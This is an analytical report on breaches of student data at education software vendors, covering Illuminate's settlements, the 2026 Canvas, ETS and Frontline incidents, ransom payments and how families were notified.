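Illuminate confirmed the breach on 8 January 2022 and contacted the New York districts it had identified between 25 March and 5 April. New York City learned that the attacker had taken the data of about 820,000 current and former students. THE Journal's *IO Classroom Cyberattack in January Compromised Personal Data* (2022) cited Doug Levin of the K12 Security Information Exchange as saying this was then the largest known breach of student data at a single US district. Other districts around the country received their first notices as late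 as July.

Renaissance Learning, a larger education software company, bought Illuminate that April. In 2023, Illuminate discovered that the original analysis had missed many people. The number of affected New York students rose from about 1.1 million to 1.7 million, and the number of schools from just over 500 to about 750. Illuminate told the New York schools in September 2023. The FTC describes a further round of notices in October 2023, 21 months after the breach, which covered nearly 387,000 newly identified students. The FTC does not explain how these students relate to the roughly 600,000 added in New York.

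Families waited even longer to be told. New York City began sending letters to more than 380,000 additional students only around the start of May 2024, according to a New York Post report cited in *More than 380,000 additional NYC students had info breached* (Dissent, 2024). These students are probably largely the same people as the FTC's 387,000. If so, about seven months of their wait came after Illuminate had told the city.

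The two delays seem to have different causes. In early 2022 Illuminate knew it had been breached but took 11 weeks to contact New York districts that it had promised to tell within a day or two. In 2023 it was notifying people whose records it had previously failed to identify. The FTC attributes much of this to the lack of an inventory showing whose data the company held and where. Without one, a vendor would struggle to meet a 24-hour deadline because it might not know which districts' data had been exposed.

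### The three-state settlement

The attorneys general of California, Connecticut and New York announced their settlements together on 6 November 2025. The California and Connecticut cases were the first under those states' student data laws. The New York case was the second major one under that state's law, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EdTech Provider Agrees to $5.1 Million Settlement with Three State Attorneys General* (2025), a law firm's summary.

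| State | Students affected | Payment | Student data law |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 434,000 or 3 million | $3.25 million | K-12 Pupil Online Personal Information Protection Act (KOPIPA) |
| New York | 1.7 million | $1.7 million | Education Law 2-d |
| Connecticut | 28,610 | $150,000 | Student Data Privacy Law |

The Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Enters into Settlement in First Action* (2025) includes both California figures without explaining the difference. California's complaint refers to "millions of students", which fits the higher figure. Using that figure, Illuminate paid California about $1.08 per student, close to the $1 it paid New York, while it paid Connecticut just over $5.

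California also argued that because Illuminate stored medical information for schools, it had to meet the same standard of confidentiality as a healthcare provider. If courts accepted this argument, it could affect any vendor that stores special education records. But the case settled before any court ruled on it, and the medical confidentiality law is not among the statutes that the judgment requires Illuminate to obey.

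The states' technical requirements closely match what went wrong in the breach. The California Attorney General's *Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction* requires Illuminate to end a user's access within 24 hours after the user stops needing it, and to check its active accounts against a list of people who have left at least every quarter. Illuminate must store backups in a separate part of the network and review its logs in real time. It must also remind districts to review the data it holds for them when they sign or renew a contract. An independent assessor must check all of this every year for five years, and the safeguards must stay in place for seven.

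New York focused more on deletion. Illuminate must let districts choose students whose data it will delete, once in 2026 and twice a year after that. Its standard contract must provide for deletion within 90 days after the contract ends, though Illuminate can keep data from student information systems for a year and a district can agree to different terms. Illuminate must also fix serious vulnerabilities within 30 days of detecting them. Connecticut required the company to make all its contracts with the state's districts comply with state law.

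### What the FTC changed after public comment

The FTC announced its proposed order on 1 December 2025 and took comments until 5 January 2026. The order's original wording on deletion was loose. It required Illuminate to delete data that it was not keeping "in connection with" its services or at a customer's request, according to the FTC's summary in the Federal Register (2025).

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, objected that almost any use of the data could pass that test, including advertising. EPIC (2026) asked the FTC to:

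- let Illuminate keep only what is reasonably necessary to provide its products
- limit what the company collects and uses, as well as what it keeps
- stop customers from overriding the limits by agreement or instruction
- make data minimisation a continuing duty, since the proposed deletion clause had a single 90-day deadline.

The FTC accepted most of this. Its *Decision and Order* requires Illuminate to delete data that is not reasonably necessary to provide its services, unless a customer has asked it to keep the data. A new clause also bars Illuminate from collecting, processing or maintaining unnecessary data, and that duty continues after the first 90 days. EPIC welcomed the result in *FTC Finalizes Settlement with Illuminate Education* (2026) and counted many of its recommendations as adopted.

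The exception for customers stayed. Some such exception is reasonable because a school may be legally required to keep certain records that the vendor stores for it. EPIC also wanted Illuminate to ensure that districts followed a similar deletion schedule, which would have put the vendor in the odd position of supervising its own customers. But the exception covers "agreements with" customers as well as their instructions. A vendor usually drafts its own standard contract, and a district might agree to long retention by signing it without anyone there having considered the question. The order does not clearly rule this out.

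### What the order requires until 2036

Illuminate had 90 days to carry out the deletion, publish a schedule showing why it keeps each type of data and for how long, and set up a security programme. The programme's requirements include:

- encryption of databases of student information, both in storage and in transit over outside networks
- MFA that resists phishing for all employees and contractors, which rules out codes sent by phone or text message
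- an end to a worker's access within 30 days of leaving
- monitoring that can identify unusual activity and attempts to copy data out
- vulnerability scans every four months and a penetration test every year.

An independent assessor must examine the programme after its first 180 days and then every two years for ten years. The FTC can reject the company's choice of assessor, and the assessor cannot rely mainly on what managers say. Illuminate's chief information security officer must certify each year that the company is complying. If Illuminate has to report a breach to any other government body, it must also report it to the FTC within 14 days.

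The FTC case includes no fine because the agency charged Illuminate only under Section 5 of the FTC Act, the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices, which does not normally allow a civil penalty for a first violation. Each violation of the final order could bring a penalty of up to $51,744, according to the FTC's announcement of the case.

### Is the order too light?

Marashlian called the proposed order a "light-touch" remedy made up of basic controls that any competent security chief would already have in place, and contrasted it with the money and detailed measures the states demanded. Compliance Hub, a compliance website, disagreed after the final order, arguing that ten years of required changes to how a company operates should not count as leniency.

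On the technical terms, the gap between the FTC and the states is smaller than Marashlian suggests. California is stricter on two points that matter for this breach. It allows 24 hours to remove a former employee's access, where the FTC allows 30 days, and it requires separate backups. The FTC's rule on MFA is stricter than California's, and its order lasts three years longer than the main state terms. Even the 30-day limit would have been enough to disable a key whose owner had left at least three and a half years earlier. Illuminate lacked several of these basic controls while holding the records of 10.1 million students.

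His criticism is stronger on deterrence. Other vendors will notice a large penalty more than a list of duties that apply to somebody else. The order also applies only to Illuminate, its successors and the businesses it controls, not to the rest of its parent company, Renaissance. But the FTC could not simply have added a fine to these charges, so his complaint is more about the law than the order. The FTC did choose the order's ten-year term, which is half the usual length under its longstanding policy, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Announces 10-Year Information Security Consent Orders with Illuminate Education*, a law firm's analysis.

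The payments to the states may not deter much either. They came nearly four years after the breach, when the owners who ran Illuminate at the time of the breach had sold the company. Three states collected a little over $1 for each of their roughly 4.7 million affected students, using the higher figure for California. A vendor deciding whether to spend on security might reasonably conclude that it could afford a penalty of that size.

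Illuminate was already paying for yearly assessments before the breach, which weakens the case for long supervision. Those assessments found serious problems, and the company left some unfixed. The order improves on this by requiring the assessor to follow up on earlier gaps and making noncompliance punishable. But Illuminate automatically sends only the first assessment to the FTC and keeps later ones on file, handing them over if the FTC asks. California will probably watch more closely for the first five years, because its attorney general receives every annual report. Those reports are confidential, so a district deciding whether to renew its contract can't count on seeing them.

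A supervised programme therefore seems likely to do more than a one-off fine for the students whose data Illuminate still holds, provided that officials read the reports and act on them. It is too early to know whether they will, since the FTC's first independent assessment is not due until about the end of June 2027. Illuminate told New York that it had already encrypted all student data, disabled inactive keys and improved its monitoring, so some of the order may only make existing practice compulsory.

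## Three vendor breaches of 2026: Canvas, ETS and Frontline

Attackers took student data from Canvas, ETS and Frontline Education in 2026, each time by a different route. A criminal group got into Canvas, a widely used learning management system (LMS), through the free accounts its maker offered to teachers. At ETS, which runs California's state tests, somebody used a stolen login for almost four months to copy files about the state's public school students. Attackers got into Frontline, which sells districts software for jobs such as hiring staff and managing special education, through a flaw in another company's software. Most of the public evidence comes from the vendors' own notices and press reports, so it is weaker than the evidence from the regulators who investigated PowerSchool and Illuminate.

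### Canvas: from a free account to paying customers' data

Instructure sells Canvas to districts and universities, but it also let teachers open a free account, called Free-For-Teacher, without involving their school. On 29 April 2026 the company detected intruders in Canvas and cut off their access, according to its *Incident Fact Sheet* (2026). The intruders had already copied data belonging to paying customers. In its *Security Incident Update & FAQs*, Instructure attributed the intrusion to a flaw in Free-For-Teacher involving support tickets, which are users' requests for help.

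The intruders were probably inside for only a few days. Instructure advised schools to check their logs from 25 April to 8 May for unusual access, according to Federal Student Aid's *Technology Security Alert* (2026), a notice from the US Department of Education. If the copying began on 25 April, it took about four days. That is long enough to copy the 3.65 terabytes the attackers claimed to have taken, at an average of about 85 megabits per second, a speed available on many home connections.

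On 7 May the same group got in again. The next day Instructure said the cause was "the same issue that led to the unauthorized access the prior week", as Krebs on Security (2026) reported. But in the later fact sheet, the company said the group had used "a second Canvas vulnerability", though again through a Free-For-Teacher account. Both statements could be true if the "issue" was the free service as a whole. Instructure had either failed to fix the first flaw or fixed it and missed another in the free service. In either case, the attackers could return because Instructure kept the service open for more than a week after it found them, and closed it only after the 7 May attack.

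Instructure promised more details of the root cause. It hired CrowdStrike, as PowerSchool had, but the firm's interim fact sheet went only to subscribing institutions, according to *Ongoing Instructure Security Incident and NET+ Support* (2026) by Internet2, a technology consortium for US universities. Outsiders therefore can't easily check how an account with no connection to a district could expose that district's data.

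Federal Student Aid responded by urging schools to require MFA on every account, and said the incident showed the risk of accounts without it. This is good general advice, but it doesn't fit this breach well, because the attackers may have signed up for their own free account and could then have passed any second check themselves. Federal Student Aid also advised schools to disable free accounts that teachers had created. A district that had done this years earlier could still have lost data, because the attackers needed only one free account anywhere on the service. The Alberta districts that ran PowerSchool on their own servers were in a similar position, since the attackers used a route that the vendor had built.

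### Ten minutes of intrusion and a shutdown during exams

On 6 May Instructure announced that Canvas was fully operational and that it believed it had contained the incident. Krebs on Security reported that by midday on 7 May, students and staff at dozens of schools and universities were posting that a ransom demand had replaced their Canvas login page. The attackers defaced the login pages of about 330 institutions. They signed the message as ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to publish it, and complained that Instructure had ignored them and done "some 'security patches'".

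Instructure says that monitoring it added after the April intrusion detected the new one, that it shut the attackers out about ten minutes after they began, and that they took no more data. It then took Canvas offline while it checked that they no longer had access. The company said on 8 May that the service was working normally again, and the fact sheet describes it as fully back online as of 9 May.

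The shutdown came during final exams at many universities. Harvard, MIT, Princeton and others acknowledged interruptions, and several institutions delayed exams or deadlines, according to CyberInsider's *Instructure confirms Canvas user data exposed in cyberattack*. The University of Texas at San Antonio postponed its Friday finals, according to On EdTech's *Instructure Is Risking the Trust That Built Canvas*. School districts lost the service too. Most students probably noticed losing Canvas for a day or two in exam season more than they noticed the theft. Teachers with free accounts waited longer, until the end of May, when Instructure reopened the service to them for two days so that they could download their course materials.

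While Canvas was down, its login page showed a notice of "scheduled maintenance". Dipan Mann, who runs the security firm Cloudskope, criticised this wording, which is hard to defend because users had just seen a ransom demand on the same page. Mann also argued that ShinyHunters had breached Instructure at least three times in eight months. His count includes a 2025 theft of files from the University of Pennsylvania, in which Canvas was reportedly part of the attackers' route. This claim is weaker, because an attacker who steals a university employee's login can get into that university's Canvas without any flaw in Instructure's systems. The Pennsylvania case therefore doesn't show that Instructure had already missed the weakness used in 2026.

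The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) wrote to Instructure's chief executive on 11 May and asked for a briefing by 21 May on both intrusions, the data involved and the company's work with federal agencies. It criticised Instructure's "apparent failure to fully remediate the underlying vulnerabilities" between the attacks. The letter opened an inquiry and relied on Instructure's statements and press reports, so it doesn't independently confirm the cause or scale of the intrusions.

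State officials had little federal help in the meantime. Michael Klein of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, coordinated state leaders' response and felt like "one person holding together a sector", according to the institute's *Between a Breach and a Hard Place* (2026).

### What ShinyHunters claimed and what Instructure confirmed

ShinyHunters claimed to have data on 275 million students, teachers and other staff at 8,809 institutions. *ShinyHunters Compromise of Canvas LMS* (2026), from California's emergency services office (Cal OES), repeats the claim of 3.65 terabytes of data and puts the number of institutions at over 9,000. All of these figures come from the attackers, who had a reason to exaggerate because they were demanding money.

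The attackers' claim of 275 million people looks doubtful beside Instructure's figure of more than 30 million active Canvas users, which the House committee cited. But both numbers could be accurate if 275 million is a count of accounts or records rather than people. An LMS can keep accounts for students who left years ago, and one person may have accounts at several institutions. Divided among that many records, 3.65 terabytes is about 13 kilobytes each, or a few pages of plain text, which is reasonable for a name, an email address, a list of courses and some messages. The attackers' numbers are therefore consistent with one another, but that is poor evidence that they are true.

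| | ShinyHunters' claim | Instructure's account |
|---|---|---|
| Contact details | Names, email addresses, phone numbers | Names or usernames, and email addresses |
| Messages | Several billion private messages | Messages among users, with analysis of their contents still under way in July |
| Other data | | Course names and enrolment; student ID numbers in the early statements |
| Institutions | 8,809 | Separate notices to each institution affected |

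Instructure's early statements listed student ID numbers among the data involved, but its later fact sheet does not. The fact sheet says the company's investigation had not found that the attackers took course content, students' submissions or login credentials. It also says that none of the data fields involved "are intended to include" health information, grades, disciplinary records, dates of birth or Social Security numbers.

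"Intended" matters here because messages are free text. Josie Pruitt's dyslexia could be in the stolen data if her teacher had messaged her parents about extra time. Federal Student Aid acknowledged that some messages might contain personal information of this kind. Somebody has to examine the messages to find out how much, because a list of database fields doesn't show it.

Identifying what was stolen from each institution has been slow. Instructure hired a company to review the data and warned in May that this could take "some weeks", CyberInsider reported. Instructure did not tell institutions until late July whether the attackers had taken their user lists, their messages or both, according to Portland State University's *Cybersecurity Incident* (2026). Portland State learned that the attackers had its messages but not its user list. Instructure was still analysing the messages' contents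 and aimed to deliver the results in late September, about five months after the theft.

Instructure told one Canvas customer, a university in New York State, that the attackers had taken none of its data, according to Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *Update on Instructure/Canvas Security Incident*. In June, *Canvas breach hit 160 UK unis but caused limited damage* (Scroxton, 2026) reported that the breach affected about 160 British universities but seemed to have done limited damage. That assessment may have been too early, because it came before the July notices and before anyone had finished analysing the messages. The attackers agreed with Instructure to return and delete the data, but Instructure can't verify that they kept no copies.

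### ETS: four months of copying from a file transfer site

ETS is a nonprofit that runs standardised tests in many countries. For California's Department of Education, it manages the state's main school tests, the California Assessment of Student Performance and Progress (CAASPP), and its English proficiency tests. *California warns all public school students of data stolen in contractor breach* (Greig, 2026) reports that somebody copied student files from an ETS file transfer site between 22 May and 18 September 2026. ETS discovered this on 25 September, 18 weeks after the copying began and a week after it stopped.

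Organisations use file transfer sites to exchange large files, such as a list of every student due to take a test. ETS used secure file transfer protocol, which encrypts the connection but does not stop somebody with a valid login. State officials said the attacker had a "compromised login credential", according to a Politico story that Inland News Today ran as *Hack exposes data on millions of California students* (2026). Neither that story nor Greig's explains how the attacker got the credential or whether the account required MFA.

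A stolen file can be a bigger loss than a stolen login to an ordinary school system. The PowerSchool attacker had to connect to one district's database after another, whereas a testing contractor may receive a whole state's records in a few machine-readable files. If nobody deletes the files after loading them into the testing system, they accumulate on the site. This may have happened at ETS, but the public reports don't show how long it kept each file.

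After discovering the theft, ETS disabled the account, then took the whole site offline and built a new platform. It also stopped its normal processing of enrolment data and paused some tests while it checked its systems. This breach of stored data therefore also disrupted schools, although ETS could still run its other services.

### How many Californians, and which records

News reports give two totals for the number of students whose data was exposed in the ETS breach. *Data breach exposes California student information* (Dale, 2026) gives 5.7 million, including current students and those enrolled since 2023. The Politico story gives 7 million for everyone enrolled over the past three school years. The higher number is more likely to be right for that group, because Greig uses 5.7 million for enrolment in a single year. A three-year total has to be larger because new students start each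 year.

The 7 million figure leaves out students who had left a California school since 2006 without the state receiving confirmation that they had transferred to another one. The breach covered them too, but none of these reports gives their number. A student who left at 17 in 2006 would now be about 37, and may have children whose data is in the same files.

It is odd that a testing contractor held these records. California introduced the CAASPP in 2014, so somebody who left in 2006 and never returned can't have taken it. The state's enrolment system may treat students as unaccounted for until another school confirms their transfer, and the files sent to ETS may have included everyone with that status. This is a guess, but if it is right, the state could have kept the old records out of the breach by sending ETS only the records of students it was due to test.

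The fields that the department listed are more revealing than a typical school directory:

| Type | Fields |
|---|---|
| Identity and school | Name, birth date, home address, school, district, grade level, state and local student numbers |
| Background | Gender, race or ethnicity, country of origin |
| Language | Primary language, English learner status, English proficiency information |
| Disability | Disability status, main type of disability, status under Section 504 (a US law that entitles disabled students to adjustments), testing accommodations |
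| Title I, Part A | Eligibility for a federal programme that supports schools with many low-income students |
| Title I, Part C | Eligibility for a federal programme for the children of migratory farm and fishing workers |
| McKinney-Vento | Eligibility for support for homeless students |
| Military Connected | Whether the student has a family connection to the armed forces |
| State tests | Registration, participation and results |

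Not every student has an entry in every field. The files did not include Social Security numbers, driving licence numbers, financial details or information about parents, so opening a bank account in a child's name would be harder than with the records some PowerSchool districts lost. As in the PowerSchool breach, a home address could still endanger a family in hiding. Someone with bad intentions could also try to guess a student's immigration status, which is not listed, from country of origin, language and eligibility for the migrant programme, but would often guess wrong.

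ETS needed some of these fields to arrange accommodations and report results by group. It is less clear why it needed every child's home address, since students take the tests at school. ETS may have used addresses to send results to families, but a district could do that from its own records.

### What California's education department has said

On 2 October, a week after ETS discovered the theft, the California Department of Education wrote to districts about an "incident involving ETS-operated systems". It announced the breach publicly on 16 October and began notifying families that day, with more notices to follow through November. Local news outlets then told families in their areas, as KESQ did for the Coachella Valley in *California Dept. of Education reports data breach* (2026).

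In statements that Greig quotes, the department said ETS had taken steps "to reduce the potential risk of the data being made publicly accessible". A spokesperson declined to say what they were. That matters because a company can do little about data a criminal already has, beyond watching for it online, working with police or dealing with the criminal. The department also said ETS's monitoring had found no sign of the data in public, which is only mildly reassuring because a thief can sell or use data privately. By 20 October no group had claimed responsibility, unlike in the Canvas case, where the attackers publicised their theft to increase the pressure to pay.

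The department is reviewing whether ETS met the security requirements in its contract. The findings could help other states by showing whether the contract lacked a necessary rule or ETS broke an existing one.

### Frontline: a count that more than doubled

Frontline Education told Indiana regulators that its August 2026 breach had affected more than 3 million school district staff and students (Kovacs, 2026, *Over 3 Million People Hit by Frontline Education Data Breach*). Earlier filings in other states had suggested a total of 1.3 million. The attackers used a flaw in third-party software.

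The total could have risen without the attackers coming back or taking more data. Companies in the US usually report a breach to each state separately, and many filings count only that state's residents, so a total added up from the first few filings will be too low until the other states publish theirs. Frontline may also have identified more affected people as it examined the stolen data, as Illuminate did in 2023. Early totals are a poor guide to the size of a vendor breach, particularly when the vendor sells to districts in many states.

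The 3 million figure combines staff and students, so it doesn't show how many children are included. There is also no confirmed list of the student fields the attackers took, so the harm to students could be minor or severe. This uncertainty matters more for Frontline than for a company with one product, because its software ranges from arranging substitute teachers to managing special education and school health records. A special education plan can run to many pages about a child's diagnosis, behaviour and family, so exposing one is far more serious than exposing a name from a class list.

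A district that signs a contract with Frontline also depends on suppliers it never agreed to, because Frontline relies on other companies to find and fix flaws in their software. If the district asks only about Frontline's own security, it may never learn which other products its students' data passes through.

### Smaller incidents at other education companies

ShinyHunters also took credit for an attack on McGraw Hill, a large textbook publisher, and the House committee linked the group to a breach at Infinite Campus, another student information system. According to The Record, the news site that published Greig's report, the McGraw Hill leak involved a misconfiguration in Salesforce, an online service companies use to keep track of their customers. A misconfiguration is a setting that leaves data open, so an attacker may not need a stolen password or a flaw in the code. Greig also lists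 Kaplan, a test preparation company, among the education businesses hackers have hit.

These companies hold different data, and a breach of a publisher's customer database may involve teachers and sales contacts more than children. Vendors also keep information about schools outside their student databases.

### How the 2026 breaches compare with the earlier ones

| | Canvas | ETS | Frontline |
|---|---|---|---|
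| Way in | Flaws used through a free teacher account | Stolen login to a file transfer site | Flaw in third-party software |
| Time undetected | Probably about four days in April; about ten minutes on 7 May | 18 weeks from the first copying | Not established |
| Data | Names, email addresses, course and enrolment details, messages | Names, addresses, disability, language, support programmes, test results | Staff and student records; student fields not established |
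| Age of the oldest records | Not established | Students who left from 2006 onwards | Not established |

The ETS breach most resembles the earlier ones at PowerSchool and Illuminate, where the attacker also used a stolen credential to copy large amounts of data. MFA might have blocked the ETS login, depending on how the attacker stole the credential. It probably would not have helped with the flaws in Canvas or in Frontline's third-party software, which call for quick repairs and for isolating services so that an attacker who breaks into one can't reach the others.

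Faster detection would have helped ETS much more than Canvas. If ETS had noticed the unusual downloads in May, it could have prevented almost four months of copying, although the attacker might have taken the largest files on the first day. Instructure found its intruders within days but still lost data from many institutions. The ten-minute response on 7 May was a better result, but those attackers had revealed themselves by showing a ransom demand to thousands of people.

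Districts had even less control over these breaches than over PowerSchool's, where they could have switched off remote support. A California district could not have withheld its students' records from ETS, the state's testing contractor, because the state sets the tests and chose ETS. A Canvas customer could not have closed other people's free accounts.

Old records also made the PowerSchool and Illuminate breaches larger, but most of those records came from schools that no longer used the products. Some of the people in the ETS files had left school before ETS's current California tests existed.

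## What happens after the theft: ransom, notice and harm

The attackers who copied student data from PowerSchool, Illuminate and Canvas all wanted money for it. In data extortion, the attacker keeps a copy of the data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. In an older kind of attack, criminals scramble a victim's files and sell the key, which the victim can test on a few files before paying. A company that pays for deletion, however, has to rely on the attacker's promise, because it can't check whether the attacker, or anyone the attacker shared the files with, still has a copy.

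### PowerSchool paid, and the demands came back

PowerSchool paid soon after the ransom demand of 28 December 2024. It then told customers that it had seen the data deleted and did not expect it to spread further, according to *PowerSchool paid a hacker's extortion demand* (Dissent, 2025). Infosecurity Magazine reported in *PowerSchool Admits Ransom Payment Amid Fresh Extortion Demands* that rumours of a payment circulated in January and that a Wisconsin district told parents about it. PowerSchool publicly confirmed the payment on 7 May 2025, after the extortion had started again.

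Three days earlier, somebody had emailed the Toronto and Peel school boards, among others, and demanded money for the same data. North Carolina's education department received a demand for 25 bitcoin (about $2.4 million at the exchange rate implied by the original demand) within 72 hours. Staff in more than 20 of the state's districts got similar emails, some at their personal addresses, according to Whiteboard Advisors' *More K12 districts are facing hacker ransom demands*. The sender of the note to the state claimed to be ShinyHunters, the group later behind the Canvas theft, but Dissent could not confirm this. PowerSchool said samples of the data matched what the attacker took in December, according to CyberScoop's *PowerSchool customers hit by downstream extortion threats*. North Carolina's department said the company's assurance that the data no longer existed "has proven to be incorrect",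 according to Cybersecurity Dive.

PowerSchool then seems to have gone back to the people it had paid. It told the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario that the group had shown it a video of somebody erasing the data with secure deletion software and had repeated its promise not to publish. PowerSchool also learned that a member of the group had "gone rogue" and sent the new demands. The video is weak evidence because it can show only one copy being deleted. If the story about the rogue member is true, the people who made the promise couldn't control everyone who had the data.

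Ontario's commissioner advised school boards to assume that the thief is using the data or may yet use it. In November 2025 the commissioner also reported no evidence that anyone had published the data or sold it on the dark web.

### Did Instructure say it had paid?

Instructure announced on 11 May 2026 that it had "reached an agreement" with the Canvas attackers, a day before their latest deadline. The company said the attackers had returned the data, supplied "shred logs" as confirmation of its destruction, and told the company they would not extort any of its customers. The statement doesn't mention a payment.

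Shred logs presumably list the files that a program has overwritten to make them unrecoverable. Anyone could edit or invent such a list. Even a genuine log would show only that the program had run on one computer, and copies could remain elsewhere. The "return" of the data also means little, because Instructure had never lost its own copy.

Press and legal accounts differ on whether Instructure confirmed paying a ransom under the agreement. The Record's *Instructure pays ransom after Canvas incident as Congress announces investigation* reported that the company had confirmed its decision to pay. The law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Canvas (Instructure) Pays Ransom to ShinyHunters* (2026) also described a public confirmation. But Chan's (2026) Associated Press article, *Deal reached with hackers to delete data stolen from the Canvas educational platform*, reported that Instructure had not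 disclosed whether the deal involved money. CyberScoop's *Instructure claims hackers returned stolen Canvas data after an extortion standoff* said the company "didn't outright say it paid".

Chan and CyberScoop describe the statement more accurately. Instructure probably paid, because a group that had demanded money for more than a week had little reason to settle for nothing. Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy director of the FBI's Cyber Division, drew the same conclusion in Deseret News (2026).

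Instructure conceded that there is "never complete certainty when dealing with cyber criminals", but the Utah System of Higher Education's *Instructure Data Incident Public Notice* (2026) said that Instructure "has confirmed the actor's destruction of all copies of the data", which nobody outside the hacking group could have confirmed.

### Is it worth paying?

PowerSchool's chief executive, Hardeep Gulati (2025), told customers that the company had paid because it believed this was best for them and their students, and that it had known the attackers might not delete the data. There are reasonable arguments for paying. Publication can't be undone, and it would make a child's records available to classmates, neighbours or an estranged parent, who would never buy data from a criminal. A group that regularly extorts companies also has some reason to keep its promises, since future victims will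 look at how it treated earlier ones. And one payment by a vendor can cover thousands of districts that would otherwise have to bargain separately. ShinyHunters had begun demanding money from individual schools, and Chan reported that the group had hinted that some were negotiating.

The FBI strongly discourages paying ransoms, as Cybersecurity Dive noted. A ransom can fund the next theft, and the victim can't verify that the stolen data was deleted. Allison Nixon, chief research officer at the security firm Unit 221B, told CyberScoop that the Canvas attackers and related groups had lied to victims before. The argument that attackers will keep their word to protect their reputation is also weaker when a group is loosely organised, because a member who leaves with a copy can make new demands under another name.

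An earlier extortion by Matthew Lane, the PowerSchool attacker, shows how unreliable such a promise can be. In spring 2024 he and others demanded $200,000 from a telecommunications company. When the company asked whether paying would end the threat, Lane replied, "We are the only ones with a copy of this data now." But an unknown person had stolen that data in 2022, according to the charges published by the U.S. Department of Justice (2025). Lane could hardly have known who else had received it by then.

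PowerSchool's ransom payment may have prevented a mass leak, but nobody can tell what would have happened without it. The company's clearer mistake was letting customers think the danger had passed. Vendors should give families the same warnings whether or not they pay.

### The prosecution of Matthew Lane

Lane, a student at Assumption University in Massachusetts, was 19 when federal prosecutors charged him in May 2025. He pleaded guilty in June, according to Raymond of Reuters, and was 20 when a judge sentenced him on 14 October. His crimes were cyber extortion, conspiracy to commit it, unauthorised access to protected computers and aggravated identity theft.

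Prosecutors said that in September 2024 Lane obtained the PowerSchool contractor's login and used it to reach one district's data, according to The Record's *College student to plead guilty to PowerSchool hack*. In December he leased a server in Ukraine and moved the records of tens of millions of people to it. The ransom demand came nine days after he leased the server, with a threat to leak the data worldwide unless PowerSchool paid about $2.85 million in bitcoin.

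This account helps show who used the same password in August and September, a question CrowdStrike left open. *Worcester College Student Sentenced to Four Years in Prison for Cyber Extortions* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, 2025) dates Lane's use of stolen credentials from August. So at least some of the earlier logins were probably his, and somebody was reading at least one district's records three months before PowerSchool noticed anything. The two accounts differ by a month on when he started, so they don't rule out a second intruder.

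| Part of the case | Amount or term |
|---|---|
| Prison term that prosecutors sought | Seven years |
| Prison sentence | Four years, then three years of supervised release |
| Restitution | $14,075,540.58 |
| Fine | $25,000 |
| Money Lane had returned | About $160,000 |

PowerSchool put its costs at more than $14 million, including identity monitoring for victims (Smalley, *PowerSchool hacker sentenced to 4 years in prison*). Lane is unlikely to repay more than a fraction of that. The company has not disclosed what it paid him and his associates, but SecurityWeek, citing court documents, reported that most of $3 million remained unaccounted for. This suggests that the attackers got roughly what they asked for.

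In their announcement, prosecutors didn't identify who sent the May 2025 demands. Imprisoning one member of a group does not recover copies of the data that others hold, and an arrest can set off new threats. In a case involving the phone company AT&T, a hacker posted what he claimed were stolen call logs immediately after another suspect's arrest (KrebsOnSecurity, 2026).

### From vendor to district to family

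After a breach, the vendor usually tells the district or the state, which works out whose records were in the stolen files and then writes to families or posts a public notice. Delays are comparable only if they cover the same steps. PowerSchool told its customers 10 days after discovering its breach. At ETS, the first notices to families came 21 days after discovery, but that period includes more of the steps.

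| Stage | PowerSchool in Ontario | ETS in California |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the main theft | 19 December 2024 | 22 May 2026 |
| Vendor discovers it | 28 December | 25 September |
| Districts hear | 7 January, after 10 days | 2 October, after 7 days |
| First notices to families | 8 January, after 11 days | 16 October, after 21 days |
| From start of theft to first family notice | 20 days | 147 days |

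California's districts therefore heard slightly sooner after discovery than Ontario's did, and most of the extra delay for families came after the districts had been told. The family dates aren't quite comparable, because Ontario's boards began with notices on websites and social media, which are quick to publish but easy to miss. The last row matters most to a family, because a thief can use the data from the day of the theft. By that measure ETS was far slower, mainly because it took 18 weeks to notice the copying.

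"Discovery" can also mean different things. Kaplan, the test preparation company, told the Office of the Maine Attorney General (2026) that it discovered a breach on 21 February 2026 and wrote to those affected on 17 March, 24 days later. The intruder had been in its servers from 30 October to 18 November, so Kaplan sent the letters 119 days after the intrusion ended. According to the letter quoted in teiss' *Cyber attack on Kaplan systems impacted about 20000 individuals* (2026), 21 February was the day Kaplan established whose details were in the stolen files.

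When schools rely on a vendor to report a theft, the report may not reach local police directly. Of the 21 Ontario bodies that lost data, 18 left it to PowerSchool to contact the police. Ontario's commissioner found that PowerSchool had reported the theft only to US agencies, which it understood were coordinating with Canadian ones.

Former students are the hardest people to reach. A school may have only the phone number their parents used decades ago and a school email account that closed when they left. PowerSchool arranged for the credit bureau Experian to email people for whom it had "sufficient contact information", according to a PowerSchool letter to customers. The Government of Prince Edward Island told former students who had received no email that the most likely reason was missing or outdated contact details, and that they should assume the breach affected them. That advice is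 sensible, but it reaches only people who visit the province's website. Ontario's commissioner accepted public notices for people with outdated details, but found that some boards had made the notices hard to find on their websites.

The ETS breach makes this problem worse, because its oldest records belong to people the state had already lost track of. Late notice can also make them miss the help on offer. PowerSchool's *Notice of Data Breach For Individuals in Canada* (2025) gives 31 July 2025 as the deadline to enrol in free monitoring, less than seven months after school boards first heard of the theft.

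### What is known about harm to students

The evidence of what the attackers took is strong, but there is much less evidence of what happened to students as a result. Regulators counted the people whose records were in the stolen files, which measures exposure rather than harm. Ontario's commissioner considered how sensitive the data was, how likely misuse was and what people could do to protect themselves, and concluded that the PowerSchool theft created a "real risk of significant harm". That conclusion is a forecast. The $14 million in restitution reflects PowerSchool's costs, not harm to students.

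The best-documented misuse is the second round of extortion, which targeted districts and their staff. After the Canvas theft, the FBI also warned students not to respond if the hackers contacted them for payment, and told The Record that a message from ShinyHunters didn't necessarily mean the group had the recipient's data. Other criminals can exploit a well-known breach without any of the stolen files, but having them can make a fraud more convincing. A fraudster who had read messages about Josie Pruitt's extra reading lessons could write to her parents in her teacher's name and ask them to pay for a dyslexia assessment.

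Identity fraud against a child is particularly hard to trace to a breach. It may go undiscovered for years, and by then the child's records may have leaked from several companies, so neither the family nor a researcher could easily tell which leak was to blame. The lack of a surge in reported fraud soon after a theft is therefore only weakly reassuring.

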